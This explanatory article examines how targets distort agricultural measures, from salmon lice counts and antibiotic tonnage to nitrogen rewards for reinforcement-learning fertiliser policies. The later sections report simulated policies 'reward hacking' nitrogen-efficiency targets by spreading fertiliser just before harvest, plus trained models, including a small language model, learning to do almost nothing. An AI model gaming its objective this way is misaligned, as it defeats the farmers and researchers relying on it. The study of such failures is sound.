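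Counting more fish reduces both errors. Norsk Regnesentral's *Effekter av ulike strategier for bekjempelse av lakselus* estimates that counting 20 fish per pen instead of 10 could cut treatments by about 10% if farms treat pen by pen, and by about 5% if they treat the whole site at once. This gives honest farmers a reason to count more than the minimum, although every extra fish means more labour and handling. Scottish farms have used even smaller samples. The campaign group WildFish calculates that when a farm counts five fish in a pen and reports an average of 1.875 lice, the true average could be as high as 2.905, which is above the level that triggers enforcement.

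Such small samples also make dishonesty hard to detect. If a worker deliberately leaves out one louse, the count looks the same as one from a sample that happened to have fewer lice, and an inspector can find a pattern of undercounting only by comparing many reports.

### Reported counts near the limit

Jeong, Arriagada and Revie (2023), in *Targets and measures*, made that comparison explicitly to test Goodhart's law. They used public data from Norway and from British Columbia, Canada, where the limit is much looser, at three mobile salmon lice per fish. Mobile lice are those old enough to move around on the fish, including adults of both sexes.

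| | British Columbia | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per fish | 3 mobile lice | 0.5 adult females, 0.2 in spring |
| Odd patterns in the data | Little evidence | Sharp drops in reported adult females around the limits |
| Females as a share of adult lice | About 43% | About 20% |

The drop in reports just above the limit may mean that the rule is working, because farmers who see the count rising will delouse before it reaches 0.5. Delousing does not explain the missing females as well, since a treatment that kills adult females should kill adult males too. A counter who records a borderline adult female as a younger louse, however, lowers the regulated number while still counting every louse.

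Two things weaken the inference. Norwegian farms report adult males together with younger mobile lice, so the researchers had to estimate the share of females. Some control methods also remove more females than males. For example, fish health staff say lasers, which find lice with a camera and shoot them, work mainly against mature females.

The anomalies were strongest in southern Norway and in the most recent years. That fits a response to regulatory pressure, because lice have been a bigger problem in parts of the south-west, and since 2017 the government has used the estimated effect of lice on wild salmon to decide whether farms in each region may grow. The spread of lasers could also explain the pattern. The study is good evidence that the limits have made the counts less reliable, but it can't separate deliberate misreporting from wishful counting or selective control methods. The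 looser Canadian limit is a useful comparison because fewer farms are close to it, so staff have less reason to bias the count.

### Audits in British Columbia

Lice counts can be inaccurate even when the limit is loose. Godwin, Krkošek and colleagues (2021), in *Bias in self-reported parasite data from the salmon farming industry*, used data from 91 British Columbian farms between 2011 and 2016 to compare the counts reported with and without a government auditor present. Farms there count their own lice, and Simon Fraser University's *Study suggests sea lice on salmon is under-reported at B.C. salmon farms* (2020) explains that their licences require costly delousing when the counts get high enough.

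Counts rose when farms expected an audit. Sean Godwin, the lead author, told the Campbell River Mirror (*Sea lice counts under-reported on B.C. salmon farms*) that most of the industry's own counts were 15% below the true number for one species of louse and 50% below it for another. Both percentages are measured against audited counts, so the real gap would be bigger if those were also too low.

The error was smaller for the salmon louse, the species that triggers treatment, than for a smaller relative that has no treatment limit. Farms that were cheating to avoid treatment should have shown the opposite pattern, so careless counting probably explains much of the error. Even so, a 15% error can matter, because a farm that reports 2.6 salmon lice per fish would really have about 3.1 and should be over the limit.

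The industry called the claims "inaccurate and unsupported", according to Fish Farming Expert's *BC lice miscounting claims 'inaccurate, unsupported'*. Salmon farmers also said the research had shown that lice were below the limits during the study. That may be true of most farms even after correcting for the error, because the correction puts a farm over the limit only if it reported more than about 2.55 lice per fish. But being below the limits doesn't explain why counts rose during audits.

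The fisheries department told The Narwhal that it was "very confident" in its auditing programme and that companies had corrected every deficiency without any prosecutions. However, the audits were arranged in advance, so they tested how accurately staff counted when they expected an audit. Godwin and colleagues recommended independent counters, or unannounced audits after the company had collected its data.

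The two studies' results are compatible. If staff miss the same share of lice at every level of infestation, the reported counts will not show the suspicious gap at the limit that Jeong and colleagues looked for, but they will still rise during an audit.

### What cameras can and cannot count

Lice counts depend on how carefully staff examine the fish. In a Norwegian experiment by Bui, Folkedal and colleagues (2024), reported in *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems*, trained staff counted lice twice on the same anaesthetised fish. The first count imitated ordinary farm practice, with the fish held in the air for less than 30 seconds. For the second, staff laid the fish in a tub of seawater, used a bright headlamp and removed lice with tweezers. Staff found more lice with the careful method, and its results agreed better with those from an automatic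 camera.

Lice counts tend to be too low even when workers count honestly. Lice fall off when workers crowd and net the fish, and the smallest lice are hard to see on wet skin. The sampled fish may also carry more or fewer lice than the rest, because the fish nearest the surface are easiest to catch.

The camera in the experiment, made by the Norwegian company OptoScale, hangs in the pen and photographs passing fish day and night. Its software finds each fish, measures its distance from the camera, discards poor images and marks the lice. The camera photographs only one side of a salmon, so the software counts each louse well inside the fish's outline twice, assuming the other side has just as many. Cameras solve the problem of tiny samples, spare fish the handling, and stop staff from choosing which fish to count or how to classify a doubtful louse.

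Cameras still can't reliably identify young lice that are fixed to the skin, because they are too small. These lice don't count towards the limit, but a farmer who overlooks them loses the warning that many adults are on the way. Cameras can also mistake another species, the sea louse *Caligus elongatus*, for young salmon lice. Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025*, describe farms where manual checks gave a better overview of the number and stages of lice than data from laser systems.

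Norway's approval process for cameras could also preserve the undercounting. Farmers need a dispensation from the Norwegian Food Safety Authority to report automatic counts. When Bui and colleagues began their project, the authority had based every dispensation on close agreement with manual counts from the same pens. If those manual counts are too low, a supplier that tunes its software to match them will get approval for software that also undercounts. Bui and colleagues therefore drew up a standard procedure for the manual counts used in these tests. OptoScale had staff on the project and has an interest in the outcome, but the comparison between quick and careful manual counts doesn't depend on its camera.

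Some farmers fear that a camera will find more lice than their staff do, and that they will have to delouse earlier as a result. A voluntary switch to cameras would then attract mainly the farms with the least to lose from a higher count. If suppliers' systems give different counts, farmers will also have a reason to buy the one with the lowest counts, even if every supplier is honest.

### Injuries from delousing

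Even if lice counts were perfectly accurate, farms would still cause harm by complying with the lice limit. Farmers once controlled lice mainly with medicines, but the lice became resistant. In 2015 Norwegian farms reported 2,754 treatment weeks with medicines and 201 with other methods. In 2025 they reported 628 with medicines and 3,918 with other methods. A treatment week is a week in which a site reports delousing, usually in only some of its pens.

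The other methods include using warm water, brushes or water jets, and fresh water. Most require workers to crowd the fish and pump them through equipment, which can tear fins, strip scales and damage gills. Warm water removes lice most effectively at the temperatures that harm the fish most. In a 2025 survey of fish health staff and inspectors, a third said that treatments using warm water alone most commonly ran at 33–34°C. Studies have shown that such temperatures are painful for the fish, but the Food Safety Authority did not carry out a ban it had announced.

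Injuries made up 33.5% of recorded causes of death in 2025, the largest category, at 408 sites that account for nearly half of Norway's salmon farms at sea. Not all of these injuries came from delousing, but 80 of 119 survey respondents ranked delousing injuries among the most important causes of death, more than chose any other problem. Illness makes delousing more dangerous, since salmon with diseased gills cope badly with crowding and low oxygen.

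| Year | Weeks with medicines | Weeks with other methods | Salmon mortality at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 968 | 2,830 | 15.5% |
| 2022 | 1,031 | 3,145 | 16.1% |
| 2023 | 974 | 2,609 | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 774 | 3,163 | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 628 | 3,918 | 14.2% |

Mortality, the estimated risk that a salmon dies during a year at sea, fell in 2025 despite a record number of non-medicinal treatments, so the number of treatments alone doesn't determine how many fish die. Some diseases became less common, nearly all newly stocked salmon had a new vaccine against winter ulcers, and some staff reported gentler equipment and more experienced crews. Farms are also increasingly shortening the time salmon spend at sea by keeping young fish on land longer. Still, about 55 million salmon died in the sea pens that year.

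Farmers can also comply by slaughtering early, but the fish are then smaller. *Declining size-at-harvest in Norwegian salmon aquaculture* (2022), which covers 1,054 farms, found that average harvest weight fell by 310 g, or 6.6%, between 2012 and 2021, and that fish were smallest in months with delousing. Farmers can also stock cleaner fish, smaller species that eat lice off the salmon, but many of these die. Norwegian farms stocked about 19 million in 2025 and recorded 12.7 million deaths.

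The lice limit exists mainly to protect wild salmon, and it does not account for how delousing affects farmed salmon. A vet or fish health biologist must approve each treatment and can refuse if the fish are too weak. In a 2025 survey by Tekna, a Norwegian professional association, one in three of these specialists worried about losing work if they disagreed with a farmer about when to delouse.

Norway's rules on growth contain a similar gap. A farm in a region with too many lice can apply for an exemption that lets it expand or avoid a cut if it keeps its own lice low and gives each fish no more than one medicinal and six non-medicinal treatments. Moldal and colleagues point out that no public evidence shows that six non-medicinal treatments are acceptable for the same fish. In the two regions with the most exemptions, exempted farms deloused less often than their neighbours, averaging 3.8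 treatment weeks per year of production against 6.1. But some farms got an exemption with an average mortality of up to 4% a month, a rate that would kill nearly 40% of the fish in a year.

The limit doesn't fully protect wild salmon either, because it is set per fish, regardless of how many fish a farm has. At an average of 0.2 adult female lice per fish, a farm with 200,000 salmon has 40,000 of these lice, and a farm with a million has 200,000. Warmer water also makes each female produce more larvae. Moldal and colleagues estimate that farms released more larvae during the spring protection period in 2025 than in 2024 in ten of Norway's thirteen production areas. In 2025 the government proposed a quota on larvae instead, which would account for the number of fish. Since larvae estimates are based on reported lice counts, a quota would give farms a new reason to undercount.

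### Dead fish in another column

Mortality is becoming a target too. The Norwegian government wants to cut it to around 5% for all farmed fish and has proposed a levy linked to mortality. Parliament supported the general direction of the reform but postponed the most far-reaching measures until further studies are complete.

Farms report lost fish as dead, discarded at slaughter, escaped or "other", and only those reported as dead count towards the mortality rate. Salmon in the "other" category rose from 3.4 million in 2021 to about 10 million in both 2024 and 2025. Moldal and colleagues write that farms may be using this category for fish they would previously have recorded as dead. The animal welfare group Dyrevernalliansen goes further, according to MojaNorwegia's *The problem of Norwegian salmon returns* (2026), and alleges that some dead fish are being classified as something else, so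 the statistics understate the losses.

If the whole increase in "other" losses consisted of dead fish, deaths would have risen from 54 million in 2021 to about 61 million in 2025 instead of staying nearly level. The longer trend is therefore uncertain, but "other" losses were about the same in 2024 and 2025, so they can't explain the latest fall in mortality. In production area 3, on the west coast, mortality fell from 25.7% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2025 without any increase in "other" losses, and Moldal and colleagues consider that improvement real.

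Farms sometimes use slaughter vessels to kill weakened salmon before or after delousing, and these fish may never be counted in mortality figures. The concern is that this hides the harm done by delousing fish that were too weak for it. The practice isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive, since prompt slaughter can spare a dying fish some suffering. Moldal and colleagues want farms to register and report fish slaughtered this way.

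### Antibiotics measured by weight

Antibiotic statistics can mislead even when every figure is correct. European countries have usually compared their farms by the milligrams of antibiotic sold per kilogram of livestock:

milligrams per kilogram = total weight of active ingredient / (number of animals × standard weight)

The standard weight is a rough estimate of what an animal weighs when it is treated, such as 65 kg for a slaughter pig. Dividing by livestock weight makes it possible to compare countries with many pigs and countries with few fairly. But the numerator adds up the weights of drugs with very different strengths, so a farm can reduce it by choosing a drug that works at a lower dose.

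A hypothetical farm sends 1,000 pigs a year to slaughter and treats 800 of them once, at a weight of 40 kg. The typical European label dose of doxycycline, an older antibiotic, is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day for five days. For enrofloxacin, it is 2.5 mg per kilogram a day for three days. Enrofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, a class of antibiotics doctors need for serious human infections, so resistance to it matters more.

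doxycycline: 800 × 40 × 10 × 5 = 1,600,000 mg, and 1,600,000 / 65,000 = 24.6 mg/kg

enrofloxacin: 800 × 40 × 2.5 × 3 = 240,000 mg, and 240,000 / 65,000 = 3.7 mg/kg

Switching to enrofloxacin cuts the farm's antibiotic total by 85%, although just as many pigs get sick and get treated. The farm could treat every pig twice with enrofloxacin and still report less than half its original total.

German sales figures show a similar pattern. Between 2011 and 2014, sales of veterinary antibiotics fell from about 1,700 to 1,240 tonnes, while fluoroquinolone sales rose from about 8 to 12 tonnes. Twelve tonnes is a small share of the total by weight, but at these label doses a tonne of enrofloxacin treats nearly seven times as many pigs as a tonne of doxycycline. The figures don't show why vets changed drugs. They may also have wanted a shorter course or a shorter withdrawal period before slaughter,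 and national tonnage was not a target for any individual farm. Fluoroquinolone sales later fell, and by 2019 they were below their 2011 level.

Over a longer period, sales of both kinds of drug have fallen in Europe. In 25 countries with comparable figures, the European Medicines Agency found that total sales per kilogram of livestock fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022. Sales of fluoroquinolones fell by 25%, and sales of polymyxins, another group important for treating people, fell by 81%. Fluoroquinolones therefore made up a larger share of a much smaller total, which is consistent with some switching but also with vets cutting the easiest uses of older drugs first.

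Counting treatments instead of milligrams removes most of the distortion. Denmark limits antibiotic use on pig farms in standard daily doses, and since 2016 it has multiplied the doses by a factor that depends on the drug. The factor became 1.5 for tetracyclines, the group that includes doxycycline, and is 10 for fluoroquinolones. The table applies these factors to the example, assuming the standard doses match those on the drug labels.

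| | Doxycycline | Enrofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs treated | 800 | 800 |
| Milligrams per kilogram of livestock | 24.6 | 3.7 |
| Daily doses | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Daily doses with Danish factors | 6,000 | 24,000 |

The count of unweighted daily doses is still lower with enrofloxacin because its course is shorter. With the Danish factors, switching to it quadruples the farm's score. The factors are a judgement about the risk to human medicine, and they can push vets towards other substitutes. After Denmark gave the polymyxin colistin a factor of 10 in 2017, pig farms practically stopped using it and used more neomycin, another antibiotic.

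A simpler fix is to publish the use of critical drugs separately, so that a rise is visible even when the total falls. None of these measures shows whether the pigs are healthier. A farm can lower every one of them by leaving sick animals untreated, so a retailer or regulator that rewards low use also needs to look at disease and deaths.

### Prize cows in the breeding records

In dairy breeding, a manipulated number can enter the software directly and affect animals on other farms. A high breeding value makes a cow, her embryos and her sons worth more. Her owner can raise her recorded yield with better feed, a roomier pen or extra milking.

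Breeding software corrects for good management that the whole herd shares, but it can't recognise care given to only one animal. Suppose a cow gives 2,000 kg more milk than her herd mates, half of it because of special treatment. If the software has only this record and assumes a heritability of 0.3, it credits her with:

0.3 × 2,000 = 600 kg

Without the special treatment, the software would have credited her with 300 kg. She passes on half her genes, so its prediction for each of her daughters is also 150 kg too high. Other farmers may then buy her son's semen because her feed raised his predicted value.

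Some owners have inflated records on purpose, as Rauw and colleagues noted, but the same error arises when an owner takes good care of a valuable animal. The software's estimate of a bull becomes more reliable once he has daughters in many herds, because few of their owners have a reason to pamper them. DNA tests also help by adding evidence from thousands of other animals, although the records of pampered cows can distort that evidence. Around 2010, USDA researchers found that the yield evaluations of elite cows were too high compared with those of bulls, and the department began to adjust the cows' evaluations before using them in genomic predictions.

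## Nitrogen advice and learned fertiliser policies

Advisers and software calculate nitrogen rates for farmers, usually to maximise yield or profit, whereas regulators and buyers set the targets for lice and antibiotics. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and a shortage limits the growth of most cereals. Much of the nitrogen the crop doesn't take up becomes nitrate, which dissolves easily. Rain draining through the soil washes the nitrate out of the root zone (nitrate leaching), and it can contaminate wells and feed algae in rivers and coastal waters.

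### From yield goals to economic optimum rates

The simplest advice starts from a yield goal. A hypothetical rule allows 20 kg of nitrogen for each tonne of grain the farmer hopes to harvest, minus a credit for nitrogen that last year's beans left in the soil. With a goal of 12 tonnes per hectare and a credit of 40 kg, the farmer spreads 200 kg per hectare. The rule ignores prices, and it leads optimistic farmers to apply too much. A farmer who hopes for 13 tonnes adds another 20 kg, which the crop may not use in an ordinary year and which can then wash into the water.

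An economic optimum nitrogen rate comes from a response curve. Researchers spread different amounts of nitrogen on strips of the same field, weigh the grain from each strip and fit a curve. The optimum is the rate at which one more kilogram of nitrogen produces just enough extra grain to cover its cost.

As an illustration, suppose the yield *Y* in kilograms per hectare depends on the nitrogen applied, *N*, like this:

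*Y* = 6,000 + 60*N* − 0.15*N*²

One more kilogram of nitrogen then adds about 60 − 0.3*N* kilograms of grain. The best rate depends on what that kilogram has to pay for:

- Highest yield: 60 − 0.3*N* = 0, so *N* = 200.
- Highest profit, if a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 6 kg of grain: 60 − 0.3*N* = 6, so *N* = 180.
- Best rate if leaching damage adds the same cost again: 60 − 0.3*N* = 12, so *N* = 160.

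| Nitrogen applied (kg) | Grain (kg) | Grain left after paying for nitrogen (kg) | Grain left after leaching damage too (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 11,760 | 10,800 | 9,840 |
| 180 | 11,940 | 10,860 | 9,780 |
| 200 | 12,000 | 10,800 | 9,600 |

The last 40 kg of nitrogen bring only 2% more grain. A farmer who cuts the rate from 180 to 160 kg gives up the value of 60 kg of grain, about 0.6% of the return, and spares other people damage equal to the value of 120 kg of grain. The flat top of the curve also makes the optimum hard to find, because ordinary variation between strips can easily hide a difference of 60 kg in a 12-tonne crop.

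The example assumes that every kilogram applied does the same damage. In practice, leaching tends to rise faster once the crop has taken up what it needs, so the last kilograms usually do more harm than the first.

### Extra nitrogen as insurance

In spring, a farmer doesn't know how much nitrogen the soil will release or how much the rain will wash away. Suppose each kilogram of nitrogen adds 30 kg of grain until the crop has enough and nothing after that, and a kilogram of nitrogen again costs as much as 6 kg of grain. Applying one kilogram too little then loses the value of 30 − 6 = 24 kg of grain, while applying one kilogram too much wastes the value of 6 kg. The most profitable rate therefore covers the crop's needs in 24 / (24 + 6) = 80% of years.

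That farmer buys more nitrogen than the crop needs in most years and is right to do so at the prices given. If leaching damage added another 6 kg of grain to the cost, the best rate would cover the crop's needs in only 60% of years.

This argument depends on the sharp bend in the response. On the smooth curve in the earlier example, 20 kg too much costs the farmer as much as 20 kg too little. But farmers can see a pale, thin crop more easily than leached nitrate, so they may still favour the higher rate, much as nutritionists set the feed for a group of pigs to suit the hungriest.

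Large nitrogen surpluses are common. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Dutch winter wheat in which more than half of the fields received at least 80 kg more nitrogen per hectare than was removed in the harvested grain. It also cites a study of Dutch potatoes that found large differences in surplus without similarly large differences in yield. Some of the potato farmers could probably have used less nitrogen with little loss of yield.

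### What variable-rate tools save

The best nitrogen rate can also vary within a field. Researchers at an English farm described in AHDB's *Testing smarter nitrogen approaches at Strategic Cereal Farms* used soil scans and yield maps from 12 harvests to divide fields into seven zones. The most profitable rate varied by almost 80 kg per hectare across one field of winter wheat.

A variable-rate spreader sets its fertiliser rate from a map or from a sensor that measures light reflected by the crop. Agroscope's *SMAFER*, a Swiss research project, is exploring how to monitor the crop's nitrogen status with drones and satellites, and nitrate in the soil with sensors. Pale leaves in an image can indicate a lack of nitrogen, but drought, disease and waterlogging also turn leaves pale. A program that treats every pale patch as short of nitrogen will put fertiliser where the plants can't use it.

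Varying the fertiliser rate across a field doesn't necessarily reduce the total. If half of a field needs 140 kg per hectare and the other half needs 220, a flat rate of 180 uses as much fertiliser as giving each half what it needs. Varying the rate still removes a surplus of 40 kg per hectare from the half that needs less, so leaching could fall even though the farmer buys the same amount.

Demonstrations in The Furrow's *Variable N Fertiliser Application* fit this pattern. They used about as much fertiliser in total as a flat rate would but distributed it differently, and margins rose in five of six cases. Six demonstrations are too few to show a typical gain, and The Furrow is a magazine published by John Deere, which sells this kind of equipment.

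*Site-Specific Drivers of Sensor-Based Nitrogen Management* (Paccioretti, Puntel and colleagues, 2025) compared sensor-based nitrogen rates with farmers' usual practice in independent trials covering 17 combinations of field and season. In maize, the sensors cut nitrogen use by an average of 40 kg per hectare without reducing yield. In wheat, the differences were not statistically significant. A larger set of 57 trials suggested that the benefit in maize depends on the field, with sensors doing better than usual practice where yields varied moderately or a lot.

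Sensors can still improve nitrogen advice for wheat. Science Societies' *Smarter nitrogen decisions for winter wheat* (2025) reports that researchers in Nebraska tested five models across nine field-season combinations. The models that used sensor data predicted the economically optimal nitrogen rate up to three times more accurately than fixed recommendations did. More accurate predictions reduce nitrogen use only where farmers had been applying more than that rate.

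These trials give good evidence that sensors can reduce fertiliser use in maize, but weaker evidence about leaching, which also depends on the soil and on rainfall after harvest. Even a sensor that found the economic optimum perfectly would bring the illustrative field to 180 kg, not 160, because the farmer's profit doesn't include the damage to water.

### Learning a fertiliser policy in a simulator

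Sensor-based tools are already used on commercial farms, but fertiliser policies trained by reinforcement learning are mostly still limited to simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. The reward function sets the score. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations, such as soil moisture and crop growth stage, into an action, such as spreading 40 kg of nitrogen.

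A program that learned this way on a real field would need thousands of seasons, so researchers use crop simulators, which calculate growth, soil water and nitrogen day by day. One of the most widely used is DSSAT, the Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer.

An early example that later researchers built on is Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*. Their policy for maize received this reward on harvest day:

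*r* = *w*₁*Y* − *w*₂*a* − *w*₃*L* − *w*₄*P*

On every other day, it received only the costs:

*r* = −*w*₂*a* − *w*₃*L* − *w*₄*P*

- *Y* is yield.
- *a* is the nitrogen applied that day.
- *L* is the nitrate leached that day.
- *P* is a penalty for excess. On days when the policy fertilises, it is the season's total so far minus an allowed total. On other days it is zero.

Wu and colleagues set the first three weights to 0.1 and the last to 1. As printed, the formula makes *P* negative when the total is below the allowance, which would reward the policy for fertilising. Their published scores fit a version in which *P* never falls below zero, so the problem seems to be in the printed formula rather than the experiment.

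"Yield" here meant the weight of the whole plant above ground, although farmers mostly sell the grain. The objective also penalised a kilogram of leached nitrogen no more than the loss of a kilogram of plant material. In the Florida simulation, the policy leached 33 kg per hectare, which took 3.3 points off a score of about 620. Like piglet survival in LP5, leaching was in the objective but had little weight.

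The policy still reduced leaching in Florida. When it applied 80 kg of nitrogen, 33 kg leached, while a standard single application of 80 kg led to 65 kg of leaching and produced about a quarter less plant material. In Iowa, the policy used 240 kg and matched the plant weight from a standard 280 kg application.

These comparisons favour the policy because the simulator used one season's weather for each place in both training and testing. A policy trained on the same storm hundreds of times can learn to fertilise after it, even without a forecast.

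### Five rewards for the same maize

The same research group then changed the reward and looked at what happened. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, let policies control both nitrogen and irrigation. The profit reward, in dollars per hectare over a season, was:

0.158 × yield − 0.79 × nitrogen − 1.1 × water

Three other rewards made water free, made nitrogen free, or doubled the price of nitrogen. The fifth added leaching:

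0.2 × yield − nitrogen − water − 5 × leaching

The fifth reward subtracts as much for each kilogram of leached nitrogen as it adds for 25 kg of grain. The table shows the results for simulated maize in Florida, in kilograms per hectare except for water.

| Reward | Nitrogen applied | Water (mm) | Nitrogen leached | Grain yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice, no learning | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
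| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Profit with free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Profit with free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Profit with nitrogen at double price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Profit with a leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |

When nitrogen was free, the policy applied nearly 20 tonnes of it per hectare. That is equivalent to spreading more than 4 kg per square metre of urea, a common fertiliser that is 46% nitrogen. The policy produced only 13 kg more grain than the profit policy, but the reward did not penalise the extra nitrogen. This is the simplest form of omission, although the scenario is unrealistic because farmers have to pay for nitrogen.

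Adding a leaching penalty to the reward made almost no difference. The policy trained with the penalty caused 3 kg more leaching than the one trained on profit alone, and it scored slightly lower than that policy even on the reward that included the penalty. Training therefore hadn't found the best policy for that reward, so the small difference in leaching means little. Most of the improvement over standard advice came from wasting less nitrogen and water, which the profit reward already encouraged.

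In the simulation of Zaragoza in Spain, standard practice leached only about 4 kg per hectare, so there was little leaching to prevent. The profit policy leached none, but its yield was about 5% lower. A reward that looks harmless in these two places could still do damage where a profitable dose leaches heavily.

### Gaming nitrogen efficiency

Researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands developed another training environment, CropGym, for winter wheat. In its first version, described in *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021), the reward was the extra grain compared with an unfertilised crop, minus β times the weight of fertiliser. The researchers said that β near 1 would represent a Dutch farmer's profit and that a higher value would favour the environment. They set β to 10, which would give a rate of 167 kg on the illustrative curve. The penalty is the same for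 a kilogram of fertiliser that the crop takes up as for one that leaches.

In 2025, Baja and colleagues tried to reward efficient nitrogen use directly. Nitrogen use efficiency is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen entering the field from fertiliser, seed and the air. Nitrogen surplus is the input minus the nitrogen in the grain. They aimed for an efficiency between 0.5 and 0.9 and a surplus between 0 and 40 kg per hectare. An efficiency above 0.9 suggests soil mining, in which crops run down the soil's nitrogen reserves.

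In early experiments, the policies exploited the target by withholding fertiliser for most of the season and then spreading it just before harvest. Baja and colleagues call this "reward hacking".

A fertiliser policy could meet its nitrogen efficiency and surplus targets without helping the crop. In a hypothetical example, the grain contains 100 kg of nitrogen but the field received only 60 kg, so the efficiency is 1.67 and the surplus is −40 kg. If the policy spreads another 60 kg just before harvest, the input rises to 120 kg, the efficiency falls to 0.83 and the surplus rises to 20 kg. Both figures are now on target, but the crop has no time to use the late dose, and autumn rain can wash it away.

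Baja and colleagues added constraints to stop this. They allowed at most four applications and none after flowering. Training raised the penalty for as long as the policy broke these limits. They then compared policies trained on different rewards, using 39 years of Dutch weather. The table gives the median of each measure across years and training runs.

| Reward or practice | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
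|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, surplus and yield | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 43 | 1,440 |
| Yield minus fertiliser and leaching | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 35 | 1,390 |
| Profit | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 46 | 1,490 |
| Extra yield minus fertiliser | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 48 | 1,460 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 45 | 1,490 |

The second reward is Tao and colleagues' leaching reward without the water term. The policy trained with it lost the least nitrogen, but its median surplus was negative, so in many years the crop took more nitrogen from the soil than the farmer added. Over many seasons, this would make the soil less fertile, which a one-season reward for yield and clean water doesn't take into account. The new reward reduced this problem, but efficiency was still in the soil-mining range in 10 of the 39 years.

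The profit policy used 70 kg more nitrogen than standard practice and earned no more. Part of the reason may be that the simulation priced nitrogen too low. It charged €20.49 per 100 kg of "N fertilizer", so a kilogram cost about as much as 1.1 kg of wheat. If that was the price of a product that is about a quarter nitrogen, like much European fertiliser, the nitrogen itself should have cost around four times as much. A policy trained on too low a price will apply too much nitrogen even if its reward is otherwise right.

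The older rewards also came with constraints on efficiency and surplus, but the software predicted these values poorly, and the constraints didn't hold. The printed formulas penalise values inside the target ranges instead of outside them. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did the same, the comparison was unfair to the older rewards.

The policy trained on efficiency used 30 kg less fertiliser than standard practice and cut the nitrogen surplus by about 27 kg. Nitrogen lost to water and air fell by only about 4 kg, a drop that could have been due to chance. Surplus is an imperfect proxy for pollution because part of it stays in straw, roots and soil, at least for a while.

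### Paying for measurements

Most of these policies use far more information than a farmer can get. Tao and colleagues gave theirs 28 pieces of information, only 12 of which a farmer could readily obtain. The others included daily leaching and the plants' nitrogen uptake. When they trained a policy on the 12 alone, it learned to apply no nitrogen or water. They got around this by training a policy that used the 12 to imitate the one that used all 28.

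Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, made the policy pay for what it wanted to know. Each week it chose how much to fertilise and what to measure. Its reward was:

growth in grain − 2 × nitrogen − 10 for each trip to fertilise − the cost of each measurement

Measuring leaf area or soil moisture carried a penalty of 5 kilograms of wheat. The penalty was 20 kilograms for a soil nitrogen test or a measurement of nitrogen uptake, and 25 for weighing the plants. The researchers also offered a useless random number with a penalty of 10.

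At these prices, the policy requested leaf area and soil moisture measurements about five times a year each and almost never requested anything else. When measurements were free, it requested the random number about as often as the real data.

| Cost of measurements | Median yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.86 |
| Realistic prices | 7.46 |
| 60 kg of wheat each | 6.63 |
| Standard practice, no measurements | 7.30 |

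At realistic prices, the policy produced 160 kg more grain than standard practice, but its measurements cost the equivalent of roughly 77 kg of grain. The net gain is around 1%, much smaller than the variation between years.

In every version of the experiment, the policy learned to apply the full 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare that the researchers allowed, because the reward had no leaching term and deducted only 2 kg of wheat per kilogram of nitrogen. The barn software likewise went to its limit for ammonia. The policy requested a soil nitrogen test, which could warn of nitrate likely to leach, only about once every three years.

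### Newer rewards and language models

The 2022 form of reward is still in use. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, used the same terms for yield, nitrogen, water and leaching, and studied the effect of faulty readings. An error of up to 2°C in temperature cut a policy's simulated returns by 11.9%, and a 10% error in rainfall cut them by 7.1%. Adding noise to the readings during training reduced these losses. This should help when measurements are inaccurate, but it doesn't protect against errors in how the simulator models the soil.

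*NDRL* (2025) argues that earlier rewards penalised irrigation and fertiliser regardless of whether the crop was short of either. Its policy for simulated cotton is therefore also penalised when the plants lack water or nitrogen. This could direct inputs to where they are more useful, but the new terms measure the condition of the plants and do not measure water quality.

Language models let users state the objective in words. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on three crop simulators. Before each decision, a prompt described the field, the available actions and the goal. A version trained only to maximise yield also did better than the untrained model when the goal in the prompt was profit, saving water or careful use of nutrients. A farmer or adviser could therefore change the objective without retraining the model, but they would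 still have to think of including river pollution.

Models trained to act without writing out their reasoning often learned to do almost nothing when the reward subtracted the cost of inputs. Tao and colleagues' policy with limited information had failed in the same way. The cost of fertiliser comes immediately, but the harvest comes months later, so doing nothing can look like the safest choice early in training.

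### Simulators and real fields

The simulators leave out much of what happens on a farm. Baja and colleagues' measurement study assumed uniform soil, one wheat variety, no pests or diseases, and exact measurements with no delay. A sick crop takes up less nitrogen, so a policy trained without pests or diseases will keep fertilising plants that can't respond to the extra nitrogen.

Policies can also fail on conditions that the simulator does include. The efficiency policy was trained on one medium-textured soil. On sandy soil, it yielded 7.7 tonnes per hectare, compared with 8.5 for standard practice. In the simulated 2020 season, it had already applied 190 kg when extreme rain at flowering stopped the crop from taking up nitrogen.

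Gui and colleagues found that training on one simulator made the model worse on another in four of six pairings. Scores rose in the other two only because the untrained model had failed to give its answers in the required format. Sites, weather and available actions changed along with the crop model, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop in performance. Whatever the cause, a policy that fits one simulator and does worse on another needs careful testing before anyone uses it on a field.

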